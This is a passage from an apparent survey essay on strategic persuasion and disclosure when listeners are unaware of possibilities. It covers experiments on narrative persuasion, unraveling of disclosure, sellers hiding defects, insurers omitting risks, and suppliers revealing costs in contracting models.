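and she sells. She has counted the patch twice. To avoid this, she would have to set her prior as if she had never seen the patch, which is hard to do when the patch is the reason she is thinking about tanks.

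### Rival explanations

Suppose the seller's agent, who earns more from a higher price, says the soil on this street is so poor that every lawn gets a patch. This story has a fit of 1 and leaves the probability of a tank at 2 percent. The buyer cannot find a story that raises this probability and fits as well, because any story that raises it makes the patch less than certain.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove a general version of this. Suppose one persuader wants the listener's estimate to be higher, another wants it lower, and she will consider any model. The only stable outcome is that she keeps her prior, because she adopts the explanation that the data were bound to turn out as they did.

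This protects the seller from an invented explanation, but it also stops her from learning from a true one. If there is a tank and the patch is a sign of it, her estimate will still be 2 percent after she hears both sides. In the paper's courtroom example, the prosecution's and the defense's arguments cancel out, and the jurors decide as they would have without the evidence that was open to interpretation.

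The order of speaking can change this. If the prosecutor speaks first and the jurors absorb her account before the defense replies, that account in effect becomes their new prior, and the defense may be unable to undo it.

Competition also puts anyone who simply tells the truth at a disadvantage. In the startup example, a persuader competing against the true model could raise the investor's forecast to 99 percent. A rival who only wants the investor to reach the correct forecast of 57 percent can do better by proposing a false model that gives the same forecast. The best such model fits the record 29 times better than the true model does, so the persuader can raise the forecast only to 76 percent.

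### Experiments with advisors and investors

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory on people recruited online. Each investor saw ten years of successes and failures at an imaginary company and estimated its current chance of success. Everyone knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, and that the chance of success was constant before the change and constant after it. An advisor sent the investor three numbers: the year of the change, the old success rate and the current one. A third of the advisors earned more if the investor's estimate was high, a third if it was low and a third if accurate. Investors knew this but not which kind of advisor they had.

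In one version, the advisors knew the true numbers. In another, they knew only what the investors knew, and the investors were told so. Each version had 180 advisors and 180 investors. An investor who reasoned strategically would ignore the advice in the second version, since the advisor had no extra information to pass on. Yet advisors shifted the investors' estimates in their own favor in both versions. Barron and Fries (2025), in *Narrative Persuasion 3*, put the baseline effect in the second version at a modest 4.8 percentage points.

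The advisors seemed to understand that fit mattered. Those who wanted a high estimate exaggerated the current success rate, but they also understated the old one, which made their account match the record better. Those who wanted a low estimate did the reverse.

To isolate the effect of fit, the experimenters had investors choose between a human advisor's account and a computer's. The computer always gave the true current success rate, but sometimes supported it with a well-fitting history and sometimes with a random one. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's account when the computer's history fitted well. This is good evidence that fit itself persuades people, because the computer gave the same current success rate, which was what mattered to the investors, in both cases.

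In another round, the computer gave the complete truth, and investors still chose the human's account 49 percent of the time. That figure is less alarming given that a third of the human advisors were paid to be helpful and that guessing would have produced about the same result.

People follow the rule less strictly than the theory assumes. Barron and Fries estimate that improving an account's fit by 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the best possible fit, makes an investor only 3.2 percentage points more likely to adopt it. They also describe an experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen in which participants chose between causal explanations of data. About 40 percent of the students ruled out explanations that were inconsistent with the data, and the share was much lower in the general population. Others chose whichever explanation promised the highest payoff, so a counterpart could persuade them with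 an optimistic explanation that fits the data badly.

An explanation that fits the listener's evidence poorly can be less persuasive than no explanation. Barron and Fries showed one group of investors an advisor's full account and another group only the claim about the current success rate. On average, the explanation made no difference. But the worst-fitting explanations left investors about 3 points further from the advisor's claim than the claim alone did, while the best-fitting ones brought them less than 1 point closer.

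An explanation that fits the evidence well can still be dangerous. In an experiment by Fries and Tony Fan, people who heard a popular, well-fitting account of some data formed more extreme beliefs than people who heard none. They also overreacted to recent data, and their beliefs swung more over time.

### Remedies that mostly failed

Barron and Fries tested three ways of protecting investors, each with 90 advisors and 90 investors. They compared the results with those from the version in which advisors knew the truth, where investors with a biased advisor missed the true success rate by an average of 15.3 points.

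| Remedy | Change in average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Telling investors what their advisor was paid for | −0.7 |
| Having investors work out their own account first | +0.5 |
| Hiding the company's record from the advisor | −0.1 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. The second result is discouraging for a committed agent, which might hope to protect itself by thinking the evidence through in advance. The third remedy should have made it hard to fit a story to the data, but these advisors still knew the process that had produced the record, so they could guess roughly what it looked like.

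Disclosure made investors more skeptical, but about 30 percent of the messages from biased advisors were true. Like the skeptical seller, the investors were misled less by lies but also learned less from honest advice. Their errors fell by about 1.6 points when the advisor had lied and rose by about 2.4 points when the advisor had been honest, although the rise was not significant by itself.

In 2025, Barron and Fries registered a follow-up with 720 participants to test a more direct remedy. Investors would see a warning about whether their advisor had a conflict of interest, with a reminder that the advisor knew nothing they didn't. The study was large enough to detect a fall of 2.7 points from the baseline effect of 4.8, but it could miss a smaller one.

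Acting on a belief seems to offer some protection. In another experiment by Barron and Fries, participants formed their own account of a company's record, and some then took a stake in its success or failure. An advisor then proposed a different account. Participants were skeptical of accounts that went against their choice, but were more willing to change their minds when the new account fitted the data very well.

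## Sellers who leave a possibility unmentioned

The predictor in Chicken, the mugger and the biased advisor all had to show or tell their target something. A counterpart can also profit by keeping quiet, as the house buyer who knew about the railway station did. A well-known result in economics suggests that this should rarely work, because the other side will treat silence as a bad sign, but the result fails if the other side does not know there is anything to be silent about.

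### Why silence is bad news

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) traces the argument to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981. One of its best-known versions is in Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986).

Suppose each homeowner on a street has an engineer's report on her roof, which she can show to buyers or withhold but cannot alter. A house is worth $400,000 with a sound roof, $370,000 with a worn one and $340,000 with a failing one, and the three kinds of roof are equally common. Buyers compete, so they pay what they expect a house to be worth.

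1. If every owner kept quiet, buyers would pay the average, $370,000. An owner with a sound roof does better by showing her report and getting $400,000.
2. Buyers now know that a silent owner has a worn or failing roof, so they pay $355,000. An owner with a worn roof does better by showing her report and getting $370,000.
3. Only owners with failing roofs are still silent, and buyers pay them $340,000.

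Economists call this unraveling. It happens with any number of quality levels, because among houses whose sellers stay silent, the best is always worth more than the average.

The argument assumes that showing the report costs nothing, that buyers know the owner has one, and that she wants her house to look as good as possible. The last assumption doesn't always hold for people with something to disclose. In *From Design to Disclosure*, for example, a buyer can prove how much she values something before the seller names a final price. She gains nothing by proving it, because the seller would then charge her that much.

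Unraveling is often incomplete, both in practice and in experiments. Most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless the law requires it, and universities tend to publicize the rankings in which they do well. One suggested explanation, which Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) test in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, is that people who could disclose do not follow the reasoning through all its steps. Listeners make mistakes too. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, they stayed too optimistic about what a silent party was withholding when there was only one thing to disclose.

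People who make these mistakes at least know what the other side could have told them. With practice or a hint, a diner who knows about hygiene grades can learn to distrust a restaurant that doesn't post its grade.

### When the buyer has never heard of the problem

Now suppose all the roofs are sound, but one house in five has a buried oil tank, which lowers its value from $400,000 to $340,000. Each owner has a survey that shows whether her house has one.

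A buyer who knew about tanks but had no other information would pay $388,000. An owner without a tank would therefore show her survey and get $400,000, and the buyer would conclude that any owner who didn't show a survey had a tank.

A buyer who has never heard of buried tanks pays a silent owner $400,000, because as far as he knows nothing is wrong with the house. If she has a tank, she keeps quiet and he overpays by $60,000. An owner without a tank also keeps quiet. She would normally start the unraveling, because buyers who cannot tell her house from one with a tank would underpay her. But this buyer is already paying her the full price, and mentioning tanks could only frighten him.

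This would change if the buyer were overlooking something good about the house. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies suppliers who gain by revealing a possibility.

Macé and colleagues define exploitation to cover only adversaries who increase an agent's awareness, so the owner with the tank does not exploit the buyer in their sense, though the buyer still loses $60,000. The opponent in Chicken combined the two methods by mentioning crazy drivers and leaving out bluffers.

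*Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) describes another difficulty, using the example of restaurants graded from A to F. A diner who has never heard of the grades learns nothing from an empty window. If he sees a B in the window, he has to guess the scale. An owner who expects him to assume a pass-or-fail system might hide a B, even though it is above average. So an owner deciding whether to reveal something new has to predict how the other side will interpret it, as the predictor in Chicken had to predict how Alice would interpret his dare.

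### Players with different pictures of the game

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's framework of larger and smaller game trees, which Macé and colleagues used for Chicken, also fits the sale of a house. The largest tree includes the owner's choice of whether to mention a tank, while a smaller one includes only possibilities about roofs. The owner sees the largest tree and knows that, unless she mentions tanks, the buyer will see only the smaller one.

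A tree can also represent what one player thinks another player sees, so the framework can describe an owner who wrongly believes that the buyer has heard of tanks. The framework assumes that no player expects to forget a possibility she can now conceive of.

Predicting what the players will do is harder. The usual approach is to look for an equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to what the others do. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, object that this assumes players know how the others behave. A buyer who has just become aware of oil tanks has had no chance to learn how owners who have them behave.

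They instead use rationalizability, which starts with every possible strategy and removes those that would be a mistake whatever the player believed about the others. It then repeats this with the strategies that remain. At each point in the game, a player looks for the most sensible explanation of what the others have done so far.

Prudent rationalizability adds the requirement that a player give some probability to every strategy that has survived so far. Without this requirement, a buyer could be certain, for no good reason, that only owners with sound roofs withhold their reports. He would then pay a silent owner $400,000, and unraveling would never start.

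A prudent buyer has to give at least a little weight to the other roofs. He pays a silent owner less than $400,000, so owners with sound roofs show their reports. Once he realizes this, he pays a silent owner less than $370,000, and owners with worn roofs show theirs too. The conclusion is the same as before, but it no longer depends on buyers knowing how common each kind of roof is.

Heifetz and colleagues show that prudent rationalizability leads to full disclosure when everyone is aware of everything, but may not when someone is unaware of something. A prudent buyer takes seriously every strategy in his own game tree, but the tank isn't in that tree, so he can be wary of everything he knows about and still overpay for a house with a tank.

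### An experiment with a hidden feature

In *Disclosure under Unawareness*, Li and Schipper (2025) tested this prediction with one sample of participants in the United States and two in China, labeled China and China\*. In the experiment, a seller knows the quality of a good and sends a message about it to a buyer, who then decides how many units to buy. The message can be vague but not false.

Li and Schipper's *Online Appendix* (2025) reproduces the screens. For the first 15 rounds, the buyer knows of only one dimension of quality, a number. In round 16, the good can have quality 2 or 3 and has a second dimension, a feature called "a" or "b". Feature "a" makes a good of quality 3 better and a good of quality 2 worse. The buyer's payoffs in the Chinese samples, in yuan, are as follows.

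| Units bought | Quality 2, feature a | Quality 2, feature b | Quality 3, feature b | Quality 3, feature a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 24 | 22 |
| 3 | 8 | 20 | 36 | 28 |
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 24 | 40 |

A buyer who knows exactly what he is getting should buy one unit of the worst good (2, a), two of (2, b), three of (3, b) and four of the best (3, a). The seller wants to sell as many units as possible.

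In the control treatment, the experimenters tell both players about the feature before the seller chooses her message. In the unawareness treatment, they tell only the seller. If her message mentions the feature, the buyer sees the table too. If it doesn't, he knows only about the numbers when he decides how much to buy, and learns afterwards that the seller could have told him more.

The seller has ten messages to choose from. If she has (2, a), for example, she can leave out the feature and say "2" or "2 or 3". She can also name the feature by listing (2, a), either alone or with one or more of the other three combinations.

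When both players are aware of the feature, the argument about roofs applies. A seller with (3, a) says so and sells four units. A seller with (3, b) then says so to avoid looking worse than she is, and a seller with (2, b) does the same. A cautious buyer assumes the good is the worst one that a vague message allows. If he hears "(2, b) or (3, a)", he buys two units, because a seller with (3, a) would have said so.

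Now suppose a buyer who has never heard of the feature would buy two units of what he thinks is an ordinary good of quality 2. A seller with (2, a) can truthfully say "2" and sell him two units instead of one. The buyer then gets 16 yuan instead of the 28 he would get from buying one. A seller with (3, a) still wants to mention the feature, because it helps her sell a fourth unit. So the theory predicts that sellers will reveal everything in the control treatment and withhold some information in the unawareness treatment.

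The results matched both predictions, but in the unawareness treatment the reason differed from the theory's. In the theory, information stays hidden because sellers with something to hide avoid mentioning the feature. Li and Schipper found that the result came instead from sellers who naively mentioned it and buyers who were then confused. Heifetz and colleagues had earlier cited work by the same pair as somewhat supporting the theory. The 2025 finding supports the theory less than the overall result suggests, because it does not show that sellers deliberately kept buyers unaware.

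It is more informative about people whose awareness has just grown. A buyer who has just learned of the feature has to understand a new table and work out why the seller sent that message. Alice had to do something similar in Chicken, and Macé and colleagues assumed she would do it perfectly.

The design may have caused some of the confusion. In the Chinese samples, buyers in the control treatment read about the feature on one screen and received the seller's message on the next. Buyers in the unawareness treatment got the explanation, the table and the message at once. Control buyers also read that anything the seller said about the feature had to be true. Newly aware buyers in the China sample saw no such reminder, and those in the China\* sample saw one that covered only the number. A buyer who wasn't sure that "(3, a)" had to be true could sensibly have bought fewer than four units.

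The participants also had little chance or reason to get better at this. They saw the feature only in round 16, and their pay depended on one randomly drawn round, so thinking hard about the feature would probably have earned most of them nothing. A merchant who sells the same product every day would soon learn which features to leave out.

### An insurer that chooses which risks to mention

Insurers spend much more time than their customers thinking about what can go wrong, so insurance is a natural setting for this problem. Filiz-Ozbay (2011), in *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory*, models an insurer that knows of every risk and a customer who does not. The customer is risk-averse, so she will pay more for cover than the losses she expects, while the insurer cares only about its average profit. The contract can mention risks she hadn't thought of. Filiz-Ozbay shows that in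 some equilibria the insurer deliberately leaves risks out.

Suppose that each year fires damage 1 percent of the houses in a town and floods damage another 1 percent, with a loss of $50,000 per damaged house. A customer knows that 2 percent of houses are damaged each year but has never thought of floods, so she assumes that fires cause all the damage. She expects to lose $1,000 a year and would pay $1,300 for full protection.

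The insurer can sell her a fire policy for $1,300, which she thinks covers everything. Claims cost the insurer $500 a year, leaving a profit of $800. If the insurer tells her about floods, she will still pay $1,300 to cover both risks, but claims will cost $1,000 and the profit will fall to $300. An insurer with no rivals therefore does not mention floods.

Filiz-Ozbay finds that competition between insurers who are equally aware of the risks makes the customer more aware. In the example, a rival would first keep quiet about floods too and sell fire policies for slightly less. This pushes the price down toward $500, where insurers earn little by keeping quiet. A rival can then tell the customer about floods and offer to cover both risks for $1,100. She now realizes that a fire policy covers only half the damage, so it is worth about $650 to her. She would gain $150 by buying it for $500,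 but she gains $200 from the rival's policy, and the rival earns $100.

This works only if she believes floods are common enough to make flood cover worth at least the $500 it costs an insurer to provide. If she values cover in proportion to the damage she expects, she has to attribute more than about 38 percent of that damage to floods. If she attributes only 10 percent to them, she will stay with the fire policy, and the rival gains nothing by telling her about floods. Competition also won't make her aware of a risk that no insurer has thought of.

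Heifetz and colleagues describe a model of political competition by Schipper and Woo, in which voters are unaware of some issues and candidates choose which to raise. An opponent can bring up an issue that a candidate would rather avoid, so negative campaigning helps determine how much voters find out. That also depends on how well candidates can target messages at particular voters, and how well voters can work out why they are hearing about an issue.

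Informed customers may protect uninformed ones when a firm must treat them all alike. In a 2014 model by Li, Peitz and Zhao, a monopolist sells a product with an ingredient that may be harmful. Some consumers know about the ingredient but not whether it is harmful, while others have never heard of it. The firm discloses less when more of its customers are unaware of it. *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Lei and Zhao, 2021) finds a similar pattern with a financial expert and a single investor. The expert reveals every possible state of the world to an investor who already knows of many, but only some or none to an investor who knows of few.

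### Can suspicion replace awareness?

The buyer of a house can suspect that he is missing something without knowing what it is, and he can reason about why the owner would have left it out. *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024) models an auction in which each characteristic of an object raises or lowers its value. If the seller mentions characteristics only when she profits from doing so, those she leaves out must on average lower the value. A bidder who has not thought of them therefore tends to bid too much.

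A suspicious buyer should therefore use a catch-all and offer less. Suppose he guesses that there is a one-in-five chance of some $60,000 problem he hasn't imagined, and this guess happens to be right for oil tanks. He offers $388,000 for every house and breaks even on average, because he underpays by $12,000 for four houses in five and overpays by $48,000 for the fifth.

He still can't tell which houses have tanks. If owners without tanks refuse anything under $390,000, only owners with tanks will accept his reduced offer, and he will overpay by $48,000 every time. To avoid this, he would have to cut his offer to $340,000, as he would for a house he knew had a tank.

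Suspicion does give an owner without a tank a reason to speak up. If she shows the buyer her survey and he decides that tanks were what worried him, he raises his offer to $400,000. Every owner without a tank would then do the same, and the unraveling would start again. But learning that people bury oil tanks under lawns might instead make him worry about what else they bury. If he now sees a one-in-four chance of some other $60,000 problem, he offers $385,000, which is $3,000 less than if she had kept quiet.

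Halpern and Piermont's model allows for both reactions. Their agents know that they may be missing something and represent it with "shadow propositions", placeholders for ideas they do not yet have. When an agent hears of a new possibility, he works out which placeholder it might fill. His uncertainty can fall, because he has learned something about what he was missing, or rise, because he may not be sure how to interpret the new idea. If he had been certain that he was missing nothing, the model puts no limits on what he may believe next. So besides the benefit of a lower offer, keeping a catch-all gives him some basis for responding to a new possibility.

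He could also ask the owner whether there is anything else he should know. This helps less than asking about the roof would, because she can prove that there is no tank but cannot prove that nothing else is wrong. If she refused to answer a question about tanks, he would conclude that there is one. But he learns very little if she answers the general question with "not that I can think of".

The law can put more of the burden on the party that is aware of more. A government that knows about a harmful ingredient can require firms to disclose it, which is one remedy for the problem in Li, Peitz and Zhao's model. Under the doctrine of *contra proferentem*, courts interpret an ambiguous contract term against whoever drafted it. Board and Chung's *Object-based unawareness* (2022) uses unawareness to justify this doctrine. An insurer that expects a court to read a vague policy in the customer's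 favor has less to gain by not mentioning floods.

A buyer can write similar protection into the contract by asking the owner to pay for any serious defect he finds within five years. An owner with an oil tank would expect to pay $60,000, so she would gain nothing by hiding it. An owner without one would expect to pay much less. If she agrees and other owners refuse, the buyer learns which houses to avoid without ever having thought of an oil tank. She might still hesitate because there may be defects she hasn't thought of, and a promise from an owner with a tank is worthless if she has spent the money by the time the buyer finds the tank.

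The woman who sold her house without knowing about the railway station could have used the same idea and asked for half of any profit the buyer made by reselling within five years. A buyer who expected no profit would have given up very little by agreeing, while one who knew about the station would have had a strong reason to refuse.

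## Suppliers who reveal a possibility because it pays them

The owner with an oil tank did best by keeping quiet, but a supplier can also gain by speaking up, sometimes about a problem he doesn't have himself. Francetich and Schipper study a buyer who knows less than her supplier about what a job might cost, such as a government ordering a new kind of weapon or an economics professor having her house remodeled.

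The buyer offers a menu of contracts, each with a quantity and a payment, and the supplier picks one or walks away. She doesn't know his cost, and she has never thought of some of the costs he might have. He can point these out before she writes the menu. The menu serves as the policy because it settles what she will buy and pay for each kind of supplier.

The supplier tells the buyer only that some suppliers have such costs, not that he is one of them. In one of the paper's examples, the buyer knows that the main part of the job costs 0.99 or 1.99 per unit but has never thought of a second part, which costs 0 or 1. Once the supplier mentions the second part, she can work out that the total might be 2.99.

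### Why a cheap supplier makes a profit

In a textbook example with simpler numbers, the buyer's benefit from q units is 20q − q²/2, so an extra unit is worth about 20 − q to her. A supplier's cost per unit is 2 or 4, and she thinks these are equally likely.

If she could see his cost, she would buy until an extra unit was worth no more to her than it cost him, and pay him just enough to cover his total cost. She would buy 18 units for 36 from a supplier with a unit cost of 2, and 16 units for 64 from a supplier with a unit cost of 4.

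But the buyer can't see the supplier's cost, so a cost-2 supplier could take the contract for 16 units, which would cost him 32 to make and leave a profit of 32. To get him to choose the contract for 18 units instead, she has to let him earn at least 32 on it. Economists call this profit an information rent.

She can reduce the rent by buying less from the cost-4 supplier, because each unit in his contract adds 2 to the cost-2 supplier's rent. Going from 16 units to 14 loses her 2 if the supplier's cost is 4 and saves her 4 if it is 2. Going from 14 to 12 would lose her 6 and save her only 4, so she stops at 14. In general, for a cost of c, she buys the quantity at which

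20 − q = c + 2 × P(lower cost) / P(c),

where the 2 is the gap between one cost and the next. The cost-2 supplier ends up with a rent of 2 × 14 = 28, and the cost-4 supplier with nothing.

### News of higher costs

Suppose some suppliers have a cost of 6, which the buyer has never considered. A cost-6 supplier would lose money on either contract, so he will get no business unless he tells the buyer that this cost is possible. More surprisingly, the other two kinds of supplier also want her to know this.

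Suppose that when the buyer hears of a cost of 6, she gives each of the three costs a probability of 1/3. She then adds a contract for 10 units at a total price of 60. A cost-4 supplier could take it and make 20, so his own contract has to earn him 20 as well. That makes his contract more tempting to a cost-2 supplier, whose rent also has to rise by 20.

| Supplier's cost | Contract before she hears of 6 | His profit | Contract after she hears of 6 | His profit |
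|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 units for 64 | 28 | 18 units for 84 | 48 |
| 4 | 14 units for 56 | 0 | 14 units for 76 | 20 |
| 6 | none | 0 | 10 units for 60 | 0 |

She now pays the two cheaper suppliers 20 more for the same goods. The cost-6 supplier only breaks even in this illustration, but in the paper, payments are whole numbers and costs are just below them, so he earns 0.01 on each unit and is better off speaking up.

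A buyer who rewrites her menu in this way is exploitable in Macé and colleagues' sense, since the two cheaper suppliers profit at her expense. But if the three costs really are equally common, the new menu still earns her more on average, about 103 per job compared with 87 for the old one, because she no longer loses the cost-6 suppliers. An EA-OMU buyer would adopt the new menu, while a UE-OMU buyer would keep the old one to avoid overpaying the cheaper suppliers.

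The cheaper suppliers' gain depends on how common she thinks the new cost is.

| Probability she gives a cost of 6 | Units she buys at that cost | Profit at cost 2 | Profit at cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 or less | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| 1/5 | 6 | 40 | 12 |
| 1/3 | 10 | 48 | 20 |
| 1/2 | 12 | 52 | 24 |

If she believes that at most 1/8 of suppliers have a cost of 6, she keeps the old menu, because a contract for them isn't worth the extra rent she would have to leave the others. Above 1/8, the cheaper suppliers gain more as the share she believes to have high costs rises.

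In the paper, suppliers can mention only real costs. If they could invent one, a cost-2 or cost-4 supplier would profit just as much from a fictitious cost of 6 as from a real one, and the buyer would overpay by 20 on every job and get nothing in return. The supplier could then invent a cost of 8 as well. If the buyer thought all four costs equally likely, the cost-2 supplier's profit would rise to 60 and the cost-4 supplier's to 32.

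### News of lower costs

Now suppose the buyer knows about costs of 4 and 6 but has never heard of the method that brings the cost down to 2. She offers 16 units for 88 and 12 units for 72. A cost-4 supplier earns a profit of 24 and a cost-6 supplier breaks even. A cost-2 supplier takes the contract for 16 units and earns 56.

If someone told her about the cheap method and she thought all three costs equally likely, she would offer the same three contracts as before. The cost-2 supplier would then earn a profit of 48 instead of 56, and the cost-4 supplier 20 instead of 24. The cost-6 supplier would sell 10 units instead of 12, so he would also earn less if he keeps 0.01 on each. All three would therefore rather not tell her about the method.

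She can also infer a supplier's cost if he mentions the method. Suppliers with costs of 4 or 6 have no reason to mention it, so anyone who does must have a cost of 2. She would then offer him 36 for 18 units, which leaves him no profit. He can foresee this, so he has even more reason to keep quiet.

Francetich and Schipper sum up their results as "Bad news are sometimes shared, good news are always withheld." They compare this to what psychologists call negativity bias, the tendency to notice bad events more than good ones. The buyer in their model may come to dwell on high costs simply because suppliers never tell her about low ones.

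With these numbers, the suppliers' silence about the cheap method costs her only about 2 per job on average, whereas not knowing about the expensive suppliers would cost her about 17. The suppliers volunteer the information that matters more to her because it pays them to do so.

The paper covers buyers who are unaware of high costs or of low costs, but not both. If a buyer is unaware of both, a supplier can tell her about only the kind that raises his profit. Suppose she has thought only of a cost of 4, and offers 64 for 16 units. A supplier whose cost is 2 makes 32 by saying nothing. If he tells her about both 2 and 6, and she thinks all three costs are equally likely, he makes 48. If he mentions only 6, he makes 56. The opponent in Chicken did much the same when he made Alice think of crazy drivers but not of bluffers.

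### More than three costs

Francetich and Schipper prove, for any number of possible costs, that if the buyer is unaware only of high costs, every supplier with one of those costs will tell her about all of them. If she is unaware only of low costs, nobody tells her anything, and the suppliers with those costs take the contract meant for the lowest-cost kind of supplier she knows about.

These results depend on two assumptions about her beliefs after she hears the news. The first is that reverse Bayesianism holds for the costs she already knew about and can't rule out. This is why she kept buying 14 units from the cost-4 supplier, since that quantity depends only on how likely 4 is compared with 2. The second is that she gives some probability to the most extreme cost she has just heard of.

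A third assumption is that her beliefs are log-concave, meaning that for any three neighboring costs, the square of the middle one's probability is at least the product of the other two probabilities. Her beliefs therefore have a single peak and no gaps. If she thinks 2 and 4 are equally likely, she can't think 6 is more likely than 4, so the probability of 6 is at most 1/3. That rules out the last row of the table above.

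When there are three possible costs, every supplier reveals the highest one, but this result takes several rounds of reasoning. At first the buyer might conclude that only the highest-cost supplier would mention such a cost, and write a menu just for him. The lowest-cost supplier might then do worse than if he had stayed silent. But the middle supplier makes almost nothing by staying silent, so he reveals the highest cost whatever she might conclude. Once the buyer realizes this, she has to include a contract for him. The lowest-cost supplier then gains by revealing the highest cost too, so she can't rule him out either.

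They argue that with more than three possible costs, a supplier she already knew about may prefer to stay silent. In their example, the possible costs are 0.99, 1.99, 2.99, 3.99 and 4.99, and she has never thought of 4.99. When she hears of it, she concludes that the supplier has one of the two highest costs, and gives 4.99 a probability of only 2/91. She offers 92 units to a supplier with a cost of 3.99 and one unit to a supplier with a cost of 4.99. A supplier with a cost of 0.99 then does best by taking the contract for 92 units, which earns him 277.92, but he would have made 278.98 by saying nothing.

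The cheapest supplier loses very little by speaking up, and only because the buyer stops reasoning too soon. In the example's third round, with the same beliefs, suppliers with costs of 1.99, 2.99 and 3.99 all earn more by speaking up. The supplier with a cost of 1.99, for instance, makes 185.92 instead of 183.95. A buyer who realized this would have no reason to rule these suppliers out. If she also wrote contracts for them, keeping the old ratios between their probabilities, the cheapest supplier would make at least 279.96 by speaking up, more than he makes by staying silent.

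### Getting suppliers to mention cheap methods

A buyer with several suppliers may be able to learn about low costs by changing the rules. Francetich and Schipper describe an auction designed by Pram and Schipper, in which suppliers report their costs to a mediator. The mediator tells all of them about every kind of cost that anyone has reported, and they revise their reports. This repeats until nobody has anything to add. The auction is a version of one in which the lowest bidder gets the job and is paid the second-lowest bid.

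In such an auction, a supplier's payment depends on what his rivals bid, so revealing a cheap method doesn't reduce it as it would if the buyer then wrote him a contract. Pram and Schipper show that their auction pools what everyone is aware of and gives the job to the supplier who can do it most cheaply. It doesn't necessarily get the buyer the lowest price, and nobody has yet worked out how to do that.

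### What the supplier's motive tells the buyer

Francetich and Schipper distinguish being unaware of a possibility from giving it a probability of zero. Suppose a supplier asks a buyer, "Have you thought about a cost of 6?" She learns nothing from the question if she had already considered that cost and was certain that no supplier had it. But if she had never thought of it, she discovers that her list of possible costs was incomplete, and she now has to work out why he told her and how likely a cost of 6 is.

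His motive helps her work out what kind of supplier he is. Every supplier gains if she takes a cost of 6 seriously, so a supplier who mentions it reveals nothing about himself. Only a cost-2 supplier could have a reason to mention a cost of 2, so mentioning it reveals that his cost is 2. But she doesn't learn from this how common either cost is.

*Unawareness and strategic announcements in games with uncertainty* (Ozbay, 2007) studies how a decision maker forms beliefs about a contingency she has just heard of. In its model, an announcer who is aware of every contingency can mention some of them to her before she acts. The paper proposes an equilibrium concept for such games and a refinement that excludes some of the equilibria.

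A natural condition is that the listener's new beliefs should explain why the announcer spoke, which rules out any belief that would have made speaking pointless for him. But this condition can work in his favor. The woman selling her house, for example, will accept $385,000 only if she thinks the chance of an oil tank is above 1/4. If she settles on 5 percent, she can't explain why the buyer mentioned tanks, because he gained nothing by it. To explain it, she has to choose a belief above 1/4, and then she sells. Likewise, a supplier gains by mentioning a cost of 6 only if the buyer gives it a probability above 1/8.

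Alice can avoid this trap by allowing that he may have misjudged her. He had nothing to lose by mentioning the tank, so it was worth trying even with a small chance of frightening her. She can therefore make sense of the remark and still settle on 5 percent. She has more reason to think that a normal opponent expects her to swerve, because he would crash if he were wrong.

### Fitting a new idea into an old picture

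Being told about one missing possibility should also make the buyer wonder what else she is missing. Francetich and Schipper acknowledge this, but their buyer cannot act on the suspicion. They point out that regulators and chief executives often have to justify their decisions, and that legislators dislike requests to fund something unspecified.

In Halpern and Piermont's model, agents keep placeholders for ideas they don't yet have, so the model can represent the suspicion directly. When a new idea occurs to an agent, such as the buyer, a transition rule turns the agent's old picture of the world into a new one.

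1. She discards every scenario that has no placeholder for the new idea, including any in which she had already thought of everything.
2. In each scenario that is left, she decides which placeholder the idea might fill. There may be more than one candidate.
3. She scales up the probabilities of the remaining scenarios so that they add up to 1. If an idea could fill several placeholders in a scenario, she divides that scenario's probability among them.

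The first step can change her mind about things the supplier never mentioned. Suppose she thinks a job is equally likely to be routine or unusual, and that she knows every possible cost of a routine job but is unaware of some possible cost of an unusual one. In routine jobs, a cost of 2 is three times as likely as a cost of 4, and in unusual jobs it is the other way around. Overall, she thinks 2 and 4 are equally likely. When the supplier mentions a cost she had missed, she concludes that the job is unusual and thinks 4 is three times as likely as 2.

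This breaks reverse Bayesianism, as the friend's remark about a surprise party did, but here the ratio changes simply because she was missing something. In an example from Halpern and Piermont, someone sees another person behave oddly and decides that person is irrational. If he then finds that he overlooked something, he should think it more likely that the other person had a good reason.

A cost-2 supplier also gains because the buyer now thinks a cost of 4 more likely than a cost of 2. She buys about 15.3 units from a cost-4 supplier instead of 14, and the cost-2 supplier's rent rises from 28 to about 30.7. This happens even if she considers a cost of 6 too rare to be worth a contract. A cost-2 supplier who knows how she thinks could therefore gain by mentioning any high cost she has overlooked, however rare.

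The second step can go wrong for the person making the disclosure. Halpern and Piermont illustrate this with a restaurant whose quality may be 1, 2 or 3, which is also what a meal there is worth to a diner. The diner gives these qualities probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so without any rating he will pay up to 7/4. If a restaurant of quality 2 posts its rating, a diner who realizes that there are three ratings will pay up to 2, but one who thinks that 1 and 2 mean the same thing will pay only up to 4/3, which is less than he would have paid without the rating.

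The restaurant has to set its price without knowing which kind of diner will see the rating. If it posts the rating and charges 2, only diners who understand the scale will buy a meal. It earns more this way than by charging 7/4 with no rating only if more than 7/8 of diners would understand the scale.

### Losing confidence in the old prior

The buyer might also stop trusting the beliefs she started with. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, asks why an agent should keep the ratios between her old probabilities when the list of possibilities behind them was incomplete. He adapts a theory by the economist Pietro Ortoleva, in which an agent drops her prior after an event she had considered very improbable. In Schipper's version, becoming aware of a new possibility can be enough to make her drop it, even if no such event has happened.

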